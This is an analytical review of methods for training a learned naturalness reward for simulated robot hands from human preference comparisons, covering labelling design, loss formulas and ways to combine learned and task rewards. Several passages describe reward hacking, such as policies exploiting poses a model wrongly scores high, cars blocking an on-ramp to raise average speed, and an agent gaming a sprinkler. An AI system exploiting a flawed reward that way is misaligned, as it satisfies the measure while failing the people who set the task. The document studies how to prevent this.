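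The wording of a question can also have an unintended effect. In another version of the game, tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could have a bad result. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would consider where a path was likely to lead. Their answers instead moved significantly towards judging decisions, which a different question was meant to encourage.

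These experiments are small, and the researchers removed 33 of 60 people from the wording experiment and 19 of 49 from the training experiment for poor understanding or inattention. In the training experiment, they removed nine of the 19 people in the control group but only one of the 11 trained to judge decisions. The training may have helped people understand the game, or the groups may have ended up with different kinds of people. Human likeness also has no correct score, unlike a delivery game.

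Still, the results give some support for leaving the task reward and any success mark off the labelling page when people judge naturalness, because people are likely to follow them. The case for training labellers is less clear. If the researchers first show everyone examples of twisted fingers, the answers will agree more, but partly because everyone has learned the researchers' idea of a fault. The brief introduction that Ding and colleagues gave probably made the answers noisier but less influenced by the researchers' own taste.

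Labellers may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach the system the norms they wanted.

### What people notice when they judge movement

There is no established list of what makes movement look human, and the available studies use different bodies and tasks. In *A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover* (2018), people watched robots hand over an object using two motion models. Seven said they based their choice on the sequence of the movement, and five on how the arm stretched out at the end. Both reasons concern how the parts of a movement follow one another, which is hard to see in a still image or a very short clip.

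Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026), in *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, had 21 people watch a simulated robot arm write letters that it had learned from human handwriting. The viewers said the position and order of the strokes influenced their ratings most. But they had been asked to judge the movement together with the finished letter, so the letter's appearance may partly explain why position mattered to them. Labellers watching a robot hand also have trouble judging movement separately from its result, since they see the catch as well as the fingers.

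People also read the same cue in opposite ways. In the virtual-reality study, 11 participants took frequent or continuous movement as a sign of human control, but participants took small movements as evidence both for and against it. One participant thought a "tiny motion" made one figure seem more human, while another figure seemed computer-controlled because it lacked larger movements. Milani and colleagues asked judges to explain their answers and found that they mentioned the same broad characteristics for human-like and non-human-like behaviour, basing their decisions on whether those characteristics were present.

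This gives some support to learning naturalness from comparisons. If a small movement can look human in one context and mechanical in another, a formula that always rewards or always penalises small movements will often be wrong. But if people mostly judge the whole handover sequence, the naturalness model doesn't receive much of what decides their answers, because its input covers only a third of a second.

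### Camera angle and the look of the robot

A video shows the hand from one side, so fingers that cross behind the palm may be hidden. When two hands face each other, the video will often show the back of one. The labeller then judges only the visible fingers, while the naturalness model trains on all the joint positions, including those of the hidden fingers. Over many comparisons, the model could learn that crossing fingers behind the palm is harmless.

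Ding and colleagues acknowledge that subtle hand movements are difficult to judge on video, but do not specify the camera's position. Showing each trajectory from two angles would reduce the problem, but labellers would need more time to watch. Both videos in a pair should use the same angles and playback speed, or labellers may compare how the videos were filmed instead of the behaviour they show.

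The body's appearance also affects judgements. In *Reality Check* (2026), viewers rated recorded human movement and computer-generated movement on several kinds of virtual figure. They rated the computer-generated movement 0.75 standard deviations lower than the recorded movement on a stick figure, and 1.81 lower on a Gaussian avatar, which can look close to photographic. If the same is true of robot hands, a detailed rendering would make faults easier to spot and reduce the number of "not sure" answers.

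A robot's physical design also affects how human-like its movements seem. In the handover study, 93.3% of people found the humanoid robot's movements more human-like than the industrial robot's. People comparing two different robots would therefore mostly be judging their bodies. Ding and colleagues avoid this by always showing the same hands in both videos.

### "Not sure" and disagreement between labellers

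Ding and colleagues told labellers to choose a side only if they were certain of a significant difference. In the study's later evaluations of fine-tuned policies on the training tasks, a little over half of the answers were "not sure". Their training formula requires a preferred trajectory in each pair, so it can't use "not sure" answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise excluded the answer "can't tell".

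The alternative is to record "not sure" as half a vote for each trajectory, which trains the model to give both the same score. That makes sense if the labeller thinks the two look equally natural. It makes less sense if the labeller could not see the fingers, or found one hand better at the start and the other better at the end. Separate buttons for "about the same" and "can't judge" would let the researchers keep the first kind of answer and drop the second. Milani and colleagues went further and asked judges how certain they were of each choice.

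Disagreement between labellers is harder to measure in the hand data. Ding and colleagues break down the answers by labeller for two tasks, operating a switch and throwing two objects at once. For each group of policies, they subtract the share of comparisons lost from the share won. Most labellers' results point in the same direction as the overall result, but some point in the opposite direction.

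This could reflect taste or chance, because each labeller received a different random sample of pairs. If five people split 1,000 comparisons equally across 20 tasks, each person judges about ten pairs per task and sees each of the ten policies about twice. That is far too few to tell whether someone prefers a policy.

A better design would give the same 50 pairs to all five labellers. This would take 200 extra answers, or between half an hour and a little over an hour of work, and would measure agreement directly. Showing some pairs twice, with left and right swapped, would reveal how often a labeller prefers the same behaviour both times. If labellers are consistent individually but disagree with one another, more data of the same kind will only produce a more precise average of different tastes. The shared pairs could later be used to test whether a language model's judgements are close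 enough to people's for it to replace some of the labellers.

### Choosing which pairs to show

Ding and colleagues drew pairs at random from the pool, always within the same task. Random pairs are simple to draw and represent the pool fairly, but many will be nearly identical, and people will answer "not sure". The researchers suggest prioritising some data over others as future work. One obvious approach is to favour pairs on which several naturalness models, trained separately on the same answers, disagree. Some of those pairs will be difficult for people too, so a share of random pairs is still worth keeping. Another approach is to compare every policy with one fixed reference policy, which makes results easier to compare across policies.

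The delivery game shows why the choice matters. If every path has three moves, adding one point to each move's score changes no comparison between totals, so researchers cannot tell from the answers whether a move should add or subtract points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore included 72 pairs, out of 500, in which one path ended early. Similarly, if both hands in every pair have crossed fingers, the answers contain no information about how people judge crossed fingers. Researchers who already suspect a fault should include some pairs in which only one side shows it.

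A few pairs with an obvious answer are also useful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues always ended with a pair in which only one path led to the worst possible outcome, and they discarded the data of anyone who preferred that path. For robot hands, an equivalent pair might show a relaxed catch and one with badly tangled fingers.

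## Training a model of what looks natural

Each usable comparison shows only which of two trajectories a labeller preferred, but training the agent requires a score at every time step. The naturalness model provides these scores, and it is trained to find ones that would make the labellers' answers likely.

### From comparisons to a loss

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a hidden score and assumes that people usually, but not always, prefer the item with the higher one. If behaviours $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

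$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding 5 to every score changes none of these probabilities, because only differences enter the formula.

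Training looks for the network that makes the collected answers most probable. The probability of all the answers together is a product with one factor per comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise. For a single comparison it is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the network scores one behaviour 0.6 and another −0.2. The gap of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of about 0.69 that a person prefers the higher-scoring behaviour. The loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$ if the labeller does prefer it and $-\log 0.31 \approx 1.17$ if the labeller picks the other one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability of the labeller's answer, so a surprising answer changes the network more than an expected one (0.69 against 0.31).

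The formula assumes that preferences depend only on the gaps between scores, and these gaps add up. If people prefer $A$ to $B$ 69% of the time and $B$ to $C$ 69% of the time, then under the formula they must prefer $A$ to $C$ about 83% of the time. No set of scores can fit a group that mostly prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $C$ to $A$.

### Joint angles and nothing else

At each time step, the simulator outputs up to 446 numbers for a two-handed task, including joint velocities and forces, the pose of each fingertip, the position of each hand's base and the state of the object. The naturalness model that Ding and colleagues trained receives only one hand's 24 joint positions and 20 joint commands from each of eight frames, or 352 numbers in total.

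The eight successive joint angles in this input imply how fast each joint is moving. The input also gives a weak, indirect sign of contact, because a persistent gap between a joint's commanded and actual angles often means that something is blocking the finger.

One network can serve every task because joint angles have the same meaning in all of them. By contrast, the task-specific part of the observation has 16 numbers for the bottle cap and 48 for two thrown objects, and the same position in the list can represent different things in each. The simulator also builds both hands from one structural description, so their observations have the same components in the same order. The researchers can therefore score each hand separately with the same network, and could later apply it to a single real hand.

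The drawback is that the model cannot detect some faults. A hand can lurch through the air on its moving base and still score well if its fingers are relaxed. It can also score well if it closes half a second before the ball arrives. Even a hand that opens and closes once a second for no reason can score well, because each third of a second would look like an ordinary grasp. The model also cannot detect poor coordination between the hands, because it scores them separately.

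Labellers notice all of these things and take them into account in their answers. Suppose two videos show the same finger movements, but in one of them the hand swings in a wide, jerky arc. People prefer the other video, so the model receives identical windows of joint data with opposite labels. It fits these labels best by scoring the windows equally, which does no harm. But if the policies that swing the hand also spread its fingers, the model will learn to give lower scores to spread fingers.

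A model can take a broader input if the training data allow it. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) presents MotionCritic, which scores computer-generated movements of the whole human body. Its input is a clip of 60 frames, or 2.5 seconds, and includes the body's path through space, so a lurch would at least be present in the data. But MotionCritic was not designed for 17 robot tasks, and it was trained on about 47,000 pairs, while the model for the hands had 1,000 comparisons per round.

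### One label for 93 windows

Each eight-frame piece, or window, has the same label as the trajectory it comes from. A trajectory of $H$ steps contains $H - 7$ windows, because a window can start at any step except the last seven.

Suppose two fingers twist around each other from step 50 to step 59 of a 100-step trajectory, which contains 93 windows. If a labeller notices and prefers the other video, all 93 windows get the losing label. Only the 17 windows that start between steps 43 and 59 contain a twisted frame, and the other 76 (82%) show nothing wrong. If the task uses two hands, the second hand presumably adds another 93 losing windows, even if it did nothing odd.

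The model can still learn which movements are at fault because many of these errors cancel out. Ordinary reaching movements appear in winning trajectories about as often as in losing ones, so training does not consistently push their scores up or down. Twisted fingers appear mostly in losing trajectories, so their score falls.

This cancelling requires many different trajectories, which extra windows do not provide. Each task has only ten policies per round, and each policy has its own habits. If the policy that twists its fingers also holds its thumb high throughout, nearly all of its windows link a high thumb with losing. Cutting more windows from the same policy repeats the mistake. Neighbouring windows also share seven of their eight frames, so 100,000 samples contain far less information than 100,000 human answers would.

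*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version of the more common method, which adds up the scores of all the steps in each clip and applies the label to the two sums, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Low scores on the 17 twisted windows can then explain the label, and the other 76 can score the same as their counterparts in the winning video. With the loss used for the hands, two ordinary windows that score the same still have a loss of 0.69, so training keeps pushing the network to find some difference between them. Summing the window scores before comparing them would probably have used the same data better.

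Even with summing, it is still hard to tell which moment decided an answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also collects preferences over whole trajectories, and it gives this difficulty as the suspected cause of the noise in its results. Shorter clips would help, but people find short clips of the hand tasks harder to judge.

How much label noise a Bradley-Terry model can tolerate is uncertain. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which such models deteriorate once more than 10% of labels are wrong. That figure does not apply directly to the windows, because a comparison between two equally ordinary windows has no right answer, but it does suggest that 76 uninformative labels out of 93 are a serious problem.

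One remedy is to ask people for the reasons behind their preferences. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people give both, and the network learns to predict the reasons as well as the reward. When judging the hands, a labeller could tick "crossed fingers" or "jerky arm". Researchers could then drop the answers based on arm movement, which the joint data cannot explain.

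### What the bounded output does

The network's last operation is a hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. The scores of two windows can therefore differ by at most 2, and since $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, the model cannot predict a preference with more than about 88% confidence. Even when it ranks a pair correctly by the widest possible margin, the loss is about 0.13.

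People can be surer than the model's 88% limit allows. To test agreement for MotionCritic, ten people each answered the same 312 questions about which movement looked best, and all ten agreed on 82% of them. The limit makes the model understate how clear such cases are, though it can still rank the movements correctly. If the probabilities matter, the designer can multiply the gap between the two scores by a constant before applying the logistic function. A constant of 3 would raise the limit to 99.8%. However, the limit may be useful for labels as noisy as the inherited ones, because it keeps the loss on a mislabelled pair to at most about 2.13, so no single error can dominate training.

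The bound also limits how strongly the score can influence the policy. At the weight of 0.1 used in the earlier example, the most and least natural windows differ by only 0.2 in reward per time step. Without a bound, the gap could grow very large, because the loss on a consistent set of answers keeps falling as the scores move apart. An unfamiliar pose might then receive a score of −30 and outweigh the task reward. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling* addresses the same problem by penalising large rewards and rapid changes in reward over time. The paper notes that comparisons show only which clip ranks higher, and many different step-by-step rewards can produce the same ranking.

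Because tanh is almost flat at the extremes, the bounded score barely changes there. If the value before squeezing is −2, the score is −0.964; if it is −3, the score is −0.995. A policy with badly tangled fingers would gain only 0.031, before weighting, by moving from −3 to −2. The bound also limits how large an error can be but doesn't prevent errors, so the model could still give an ugly pose a score of 0.9.

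### Models that use a longer history

Some faults appear only across a sequence of steps. Kim and colleagues used 300 human comparisons to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to perform two backflips in a single jump. Hopper did not learn the double backflip from a model that scored each step separately, because a single frame does not show how many rotations came before it.

Their alternative, Preference Transformer, changes the standard formula in two ways. The reward $\hat r_t$ at step $t$ depends on everything in the clip up to that step, and each reward has an importance weight $w_t$ that depends on the whole clip:

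$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t^A\, \hat r_t^A - \sum_t w_t^B\, \hat r_t^B\Big).$$

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which can relate any step in a sequence to any other. The importance weights add up to 1 over each clip, so the formula compares two weighted averages. In the twisted-fingers example, most of the weight could fall on the ten bad frames. Kim and colleagues show clips of a four-legged robot in a maze where the weight jumps as the robot turns towards the goal or flips onto its back. When the policy trains, it receives $\hat r_t$ for the latest step, calculated from a window of recent steps. The importance weights are used only to fit the human answers.

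The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant by Verma and Metcalf that takes the weights from a separate network trained to predict how the situation will change.

Later models build on this approach. *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) processes the robot's states and actions as separate sequences before relating them to each other. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds four sub-networks, called experts, and mixes their scores in different proportions for each clip, so that labellers with different standards do not all influence the same network. The table gives average results for policies trained on each model's rewards. For mazes and walking, 0 is the level of a random policy and 100 that of an expert; for robot arms, the figures are success rates in per cent.

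| Study | Tasks | Each step separately | Preference Transformer | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Mazes | 20.2 | 49.3 | – | – |
| | Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 83.7 | – | – |
| | Robot arms | 72.8 | 74.7 | – | – |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | Mazes | 17.3 | 41.1 | 56.4 | – |
| | Walking and hopping | 69.5 | 83.0 | 88.3 | – |
| | Robot arms | 63.3 | 62.3 | 73.1 | – |
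| Yuan and colleagues | Mazes | 25.6 | – | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| | Walking and hopping | 60.7 | – | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| | Robot arms | 62.7 | – | 73.4 | 74.6 |

History helps most in the mazes, where the value of a step depends on where the robot is heading. On the robot-arm tasks, which are the closest of these to the simulated hands, Preference Transformer does about as well as the simple model, and only its successors do clearly better. Even the successors show no improvement at closing a window. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the task's fixed sequence of movements, which labellers hardly disagree about.

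These results are only indirect evidence for naturalness, because all the scores in the table measure success at the task. The simple model in these experiments also receives one step at a time, while the model for the hands receives eight and so already has some history. The experts in PrefMoE would probably add little for the hands, because the hand study had five labellers. Yuan and colleagues found that PrefMoE had almost no advantage over PrefMMT with ten labellers and a large one with a hundred.

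A longer window for the hands would cause two problems. The shortest trajectories last 20 steps, so a 60-frame window would not fit in them. Several seconds of finger movement would also reveal which task the hand is doing, since unscrewing a cap looks very different from catching a ball. The model could then learn that the fingers look worse in one task than in another, and lose some of the generality that the narrow input was meant to provide.

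### Checking the scores against people

Before fine-tuning any policies, Ding and colleagues compared the model's scores with human preferences on two tasks. For each task, they took ten groups of policies, collected 25 trajectories from each group and averaged the model's scores for the group. Labellers compared random pairs of trajectories from different groups, and each group received a score based on its wins and losses. The two sets of scores broadly agreed. The researchers attribute the small mismatches to the labellers judging only a sample of the trajectories.

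This is an easy test to pass. If each trajectory lasts 100 steps, 25 of them contain 2,325 windows per hand, and averaging that many scores hides a lot of random error. The policy receives a separate score at each time step, without this averaging. A model could also rank the ten groups correctly by recognising an irrelevant habit of each, like the high thumb.

The researchers present the comparison as bar charts, without a correlation coefficient or a count of correctly predicted answers. They do not show it for the other 15 tasks they kept. A check made before fine-tuning also does not test whether the model correctly scores the new movements that fine-tuning produces.

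A more demanding test is to set some human answers aside before training and count how many the model predicts. MotionCritic predicted 85.1% of the answers in a test set of 5,823 pairs. The best formula in the comparison, based on how the body touches the ground, predicted 71.8%, and a measure of jerkiness predicted 65.5%. On movements from a different generator, judged by a different person, MotionCritic predicted 81.4%. Any two of the ten people in the agreement test made the same choice about 90% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement on 85%.

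For the hands, the researcher has to set aside whole comparisons for testing, along with the trajectories in them. Neighbouring windows share seven frames, so splitting the windows at random would put near-copies in both the training and test sets, and the model could score well by memorising them. Setting aside all the trajectories of one policy is a stricter test, and setting aside an entire task tests the claim that the model is universal.

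The hand study's network has about 776,000 weights, so it could easily memorise 1,000 answers. Yuan and colleagues guard against this by keeping a tenth of their comparisons out of training and using the version of the network with the lowest loss on that tenth. In the hand study, a tenth would be a small sample. If half of the 1,000 answers were "not sure", it would contain about 50 usable ones, and a measured accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about six percentage points.

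The held-out answers also need to come from people. Many studies use a program that picks whichever clip earns more task reward, but Kim and colleagues found that such programs often choose differently from human labellers. In one maze example, the program did not account for the direction the robot was heading.

An ensemble, several models trained separately on the same comparisons, shows where the scores are poorly supported. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) measures how much the predicted preference probability varies across the ensemble. If three models give 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, all three predictions indicate a close pair. If they give 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, the average is the same, but the data are not enough to determine whether the pair is close.

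Using an ensemble to discard suspicious labels is riskier. Yuan and colleagues tested a filter that removes a label when the predictions of three networks strongly conflict with it. When they reversed an extra 30% of the labels on walking tasks, the filter helped a simple model overtake PrefMMT, by 59.8 to 57.0. On the robot arms, without added errors, it made almost no difference on average (62.5 against 62.7). They think it was removing correct labels for pairs that were hard to tell apart.

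If the input lacks the information needed to detect a fault, all the models in an ensemble can miss it and still agree. For example, three models that receive only joint angles will all give high scores to relaxed fingers on a lurching hand. Watching the highest- and lowest-scoring windows takes only a few minutes and can expose other mistakes. When MotionCritic's researchers sorted 1,190 recorded human movements by score, they found that the outliers at the bottom were faulty recordings. For the hands, one could also take a high-scoring window, edit the joint angles so that two fingers cross, and score it again. If the score hardly falls, the model has not learned to penalise crossed fingers, the fault it was trained to remove.

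## Adding the naturalness model to the task reward

A naturalness model affects how the hands move only if the designers add its score to the reward used to train the policies. They then have to decide how much task reward to give up for more natural movement.

### The price of one point of naturalness

Ding and colleagues fine-tune each policy on the combined reward

$$\tilde r_t = r_{\text{task}}(s_t) + \alpha\, c\, r_{\text{HF}}(\tau_t), \qquad c = |\bar r_{\text{task}}|.$$

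Here $r_{\text{HF}}(\tau_t)$ is the naturalness score at time step $t$. The scale $c$ is the magnitude of the running average of the task reward. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the naturalness score counts, and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the catching reward.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the task reward averages 5 per time step. The multiplier on the naturalness score is then 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, so raising the score from −0.5 to 0.5 adds 1.0 to the total reward per step. The policy earns more in total if this change reduces its task reward by less than 1.0. For example, a movement with a task reward of 5.0 and a naturalness score of −0.5 totals 4.5. A movement with a naturalness score of 0.5 totals 4.7 if its task reward is 4.2, but only 4.3 if its task reward is 3.8.

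One point of naturalness therefore adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the average task reward. With $\alpha = 0.2$, raising the naturalness score from −1 to 1 adds 40% of that average, which is much more than is needed to break ties.

On the catching tasks, a gain in naturalness can offset a lot of inaccuracy. The task reward there is at most 1, before the penalty on large commands, and it falls slowly as the object turns away from its goal orientation. For a hand that holds the object in the right place and averages a task reward close to 1, a one-point gain in naturalness adds 0.2 to the total reward. The task reward drops by that much only when the object is about 64 degrees from its goal orientation. A more natural catch could therefore earn a higher total reward even if it were badly misaligned, while a strict test of success would count it as a failure. This may partly explain why average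 success on the training tasks fell by eight percentage points after fine-tuning.

The zero point of the score can also matter. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so whether ordinary movement scores 0.3 or −0.3 is partly an accident of training. This makes no difference if every attempt lasts equally long, but if attempts can end early, a positive score rewards the policy for prolonging them and a negative score rewards it for finishing quickly, even by failing. Designers can avoid this by subtracting the original policy's average score on each task, so that moving as before earns zero on average.

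### What the scale does as the task reward changes

The scale $c$ lets one value of $\alpha$ work for tasks with very different rewards. If the designers multiply a task reward by 10, $c$ also grows tenfold and the balance stays the same.

When the average task reward is near zero, as it may be before the policy learns anything useful, naturalness has almost no weight. Training can then focus on the task, and a relaxed but idle hand earns very little reward. As the average rises from 1 to 5, the multiplier rises from 0.2 to 1.0, which keeps the task reward from overwhelming the naturalness score.

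If the task reward collapses, perhaps after a bad update, the naturalness term shrinks too. When the task reward averages 1, naturalness can add at most 0.4 per step, while returning to the old behaviour would bring back 4. Training should therefore return the policy to the old behaviour, provided the policy still produces it occasionally.

The scale also limits how much task reward a policy can profitably give up. Suppose the original policy earns 5 per step with the worst naturalness score, −1, and an alternative earns $T$ with the best, +1. With the multiplier fixed at 1.0, the alternative wins whenever $T$ is above 3. If $c$ follows the policy down to $T$, the alternative keeps its advantage only while

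$$5 - T < 2\alpha T, \quad\text{or}\quad T > \frac{5}{1+2\alpha} \approx 3.57.$$

The largest lasting loss is therefore about 29% of the task reward instead of 40%. With an $\alpha$ of 0.05, it would be about 9%. This calculation assumes attempts of fixed length, a positive average reward and training that finds the best policy. It doesn't cover success rates, as the misaligned catch shows.

$c$ gives naturalness the wrong weight in two situations. The first is when the reward includes a constant, as it does for doors, pots and similar objects. Raising that constant by 5 does not make any behaviour better or worse at the task, but it could lift the average reward from 5 to 10 and double the weight on naturalness. The second is when the reward is made of penalties, which reverses the intended effect. If a failing policy averages −10 and a successful one −1, the multiplier is 2.0 for the failing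 policy and 0.2 for the successful one, so naturalness counts most when the policy most needs to improve at the task. A better scale would be the difference in average reward between successful and failed attempts, which a constant does not affect.

### The test of fixed and adaptive scaling

Ding and colleagues compared the adaptive scale with a fixed one ($c = 1$) at several values of $\alpha$. They report that the adaptive scale with a smaller $\alpha$ usually gave higher success rates and still gave fairly high naturalness scores. They show this only as learning curves, and the text and the figure caption differ on which tasks they used besides handing over an object.

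The comparison doesn't separate the effect of adapting the weight from the effect of making it smaller. Handing over an object uses the catching reward, which cannot exceed 1, so $c$ should normally be below 1 on that task. At the same $\alpha$, the adaptive version then gives naturalness less weight than the fixed version does, and a smaller weight alone would probably preserve task success. To isolate the effect of adapting, the researchers would have to set the fixed multiplier to the adaptive one's average value during training.

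### Why the KL penalty did not protect the task

In the second test, Ding and colleagues replaced the combined reward with the objective used for language models, the learned score minus a KL penalty. They tried it on a handover task, a catching task and the task where two hands each throw an object and catch the other's. They set $\beta$, the weight on the penalty, to 20, and $\alpha$ to 0.2 for the combined reward.

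The language-model objective produced higher naturalness scores, but the task reward was very small and did not grow during training. With the combined reward, both improved. Values of $\beta$ above 20 gave results similar to those at 20.

The most basic explanation is that the language-model objective contains no task reward. The KL penalty measures how much the policy's action probabilities change in each situation, regardless of the consequences. If a throwing hand opens its fingers slightly late, the penalty barely increases even though the ball misses, whereas an idle finger curling up may add a larger penalty without affecting the throw. Small changes also add up, because they can lead the hand into positions that the reference policy never learned to handle, where imitating its actions helps little.

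A KL penalty also cannot preserve a skill that the reference policy lacks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* explains that when the reference policy is mediocre, a strong penalty keeps the new policy mediocre, while a weak one leaves it free to exploit errors in the learned reward.

However, these explanations don't fully account for the result. Because the naturalness score lies between −1 and 1, a policy can gain at most 2 per step by changing. With $\beta$ at 20, the penalty exceeds that gain when the average KL divergence is above 0.1 per step. If the policy draws each joint command from a normal distribution, shifting the mean of one command by 0.45 standard deviations is enough to reach 0.1. A policy held that close to a skilled reference should keep most of its skill, and a larger $\beta$ should hold it closer. Perhaps the reference policy in this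 test was not skilled, or the penalty did not work as written. Ding and colleagues do not identify the reference policy.

The test also removed the task reward and added a KL penalty at the same time. It is good evidence that the hands need a task reward, but it does not show whether adding a KL penalty to the combined reward would help. Work on language models does use rewards and a KL penalty together. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum levels on certain rewards to protect the outcomes that matter, and uses a separate KL penalty to keep the model close to its reference.

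### Residual Reward Models

The naturalness model for the hands is trained without any reference to the task reward, so the designers have to choose a weight to join the two. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, avoid choosing that weight by letting the comparisons train the sum. Their reward is

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r^0(s,a)).$$

The first term, called the prior reward, is the reward the designers already have, such as a written formula. The second is a learned offset that a tanh function keeps between −1 and 1. The offset network also receives the prior reward as an input.

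Suppose one clip earns 3 from the prior reward and another earns 2, but a person prefers the second. While the offset is still zero for both clips, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the preferred clip a probability of 0.27. Training reduces the loss by raising the second clip's offset relative to the first's, and the second clip ranks higher once that difference exceeds 1. Where the prior reward already ranks a pair correctly, the offset needs less adjustment.

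With this design, people have to judge which attempt is better overall, considering both whether the hand catches the ball and how natural the fingers look. If they compared only naturalness, training would push the whole reward towards ranking behaviour by naturalness. Each time someone preferred a relaxed hand that drops the ball to a twisted hand that catches it, training would push the offset to cancel the reward for catching.

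Cao and colleagues aimed to improve task success rather than appearance. In their walking tasks, the prior reward is only for keeping the torso upright, so the offset has to provide the incentive to move forward.

Their main experiments use eight simulated tasks and a program that prefers whichever clip earns more of the true reward. In separate tests on pressing a button and unlocking a door, policies trained on the prior reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, but adding the learned offset brought success to 100%. The button task also shows how well the method tolerates wrong answers:

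| Success on the button task (%) | 10% of answers wrong | 15% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reward learned from comparisons | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Written prior plus offset | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| Prior written by a language model plus offset | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Prior learned from demonstrations plus offset | 46.5 | 28.8 |

The researchers also transferred policies from simulation to a real Franka Panda arm. After 600,000 training steps, the policy with a prior reward picked up a block and carried it to a target in 85% of trials. PEBBLE, an established method that learns the whole reward from comparisons, never succeeded at this task, even after 800,000 steps. A program supplied the preferences for these policies too.

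In the one study with real people, five volunteers answered 400 comparisons about a robot opening a window. The method learned faster than PEBBLE and reached a higher success rate. However, the interface showed each clip's cumulative reward above the clip. Cao and colleagues intended this only as a soft reference, but in the delivery-game experiments people's answers moved towards the numbers on the screen. The volunteers may therefore have answered more like the program than they would have if judging by eye.

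Bounding the offset doesn't stop it from overriding the prior reward. When the researchers reversed the sign of the prior reward, so that the robot earned reward for staying away from its target, the policy still reached 100% success because the learned offset overrode it. Bad comparisons could override a good task reward in the same way. The prior rewards in these manipulation tasks ranged in size from about 0.01 to 1, so an offset of up to 1 could outweigh them. A task reward that differed by 20 between success and failure would be much harder to outweigh, so the scale of the prior reward implicitly sets its weight relative to the offset.

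### Preference-Based Reward Repair

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also adds a learned correction, $g$, to a written reward, but its training favours lowering the reward for bad behaviour over raising the reward for good behaviour. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, is for written rewards that an agent can exploit. In one test, a reward for average traffic speed leads self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp, which keeps the other cars moving fast.

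The training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big].$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the corrected reward. The second applies to pairs that the written reward already ranks as people do, and penalises any correction to either trajectory. The third applies to the remaining pairs and penalises a correction only to the trajectory people prefer.

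For example, suppose a twisted catch earns 10 from the written reward, a relaxed catch earns 9, and a person prefers the relaxed one. Training could put the relaxed catch ahead by 1 by either adding 2 to it or subtracting 2 from the twisted one. The third term gives a penalty of 4, before weighting, for adding 2 but none for subtracting 2, so training tends to subtract from the twisted catch.

A correction that mostly subtracts from the reward would suit the hands well. A policy in training searches for whatever scores high, so it is likely to find and exploit a pose that the model wrongly scores high, but it will usually just avoid one that the model wrongly scores low. Mostly subtracting therefore leaves fewer wrongly rewarded poses to exploit, and it gives no bonus to a hand that drops the ball in an elegant pose.

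Each round compares trajectories from the current policy with trajectories from a reference policy. The reference only has to provide a useful contrast, so the new policy does not have to stay close to it, as it would with a KL penalty. The method matched or beat the alternatives even with a randomly initialised reference policy.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated problems: pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. They simulated all the preferences from the true reward. In each round they took 19, 39 or 79 trajectories from each of the two policies and compared every possible pair, giving 361, 1,521 or 6,241 comparisons. Labellers needed 10 to 20 seconds per comparison for the hand videos. At that rate, a person would need 17 to 35 hours per round to label the largest set.

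On average over three seeds, policies trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy on all four problems. On every problem except traffic, the method beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. No alternative beat it after the first round of comparisons. Removing the second and third terms of the loss lowered returns and made training less stable. On the insulin problem, however, performance eventually fell when the researchers trained a policy on the repaired reward for much longer.

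One alternative, a version of Residual Reward Models, failed in the grid world. The written reward gave the agent points for standing at a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered. All the comparisons came from policies heading for the sprinkler, and they favoured attempts that watered more tomatoes on the way. The learned offset therefore raised the reward in that area, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. The reference policy in Preference-Based Reward Repair visits other tomatoes, so the comparisons also include behaviour away from the sprinkler. The paper suggests that residual models do well on robot arms because the prior reward there already leads the robot most of the way to its goal. The original policies for the hands mostly complete their tasks, so they are closer to the robot-arm case.

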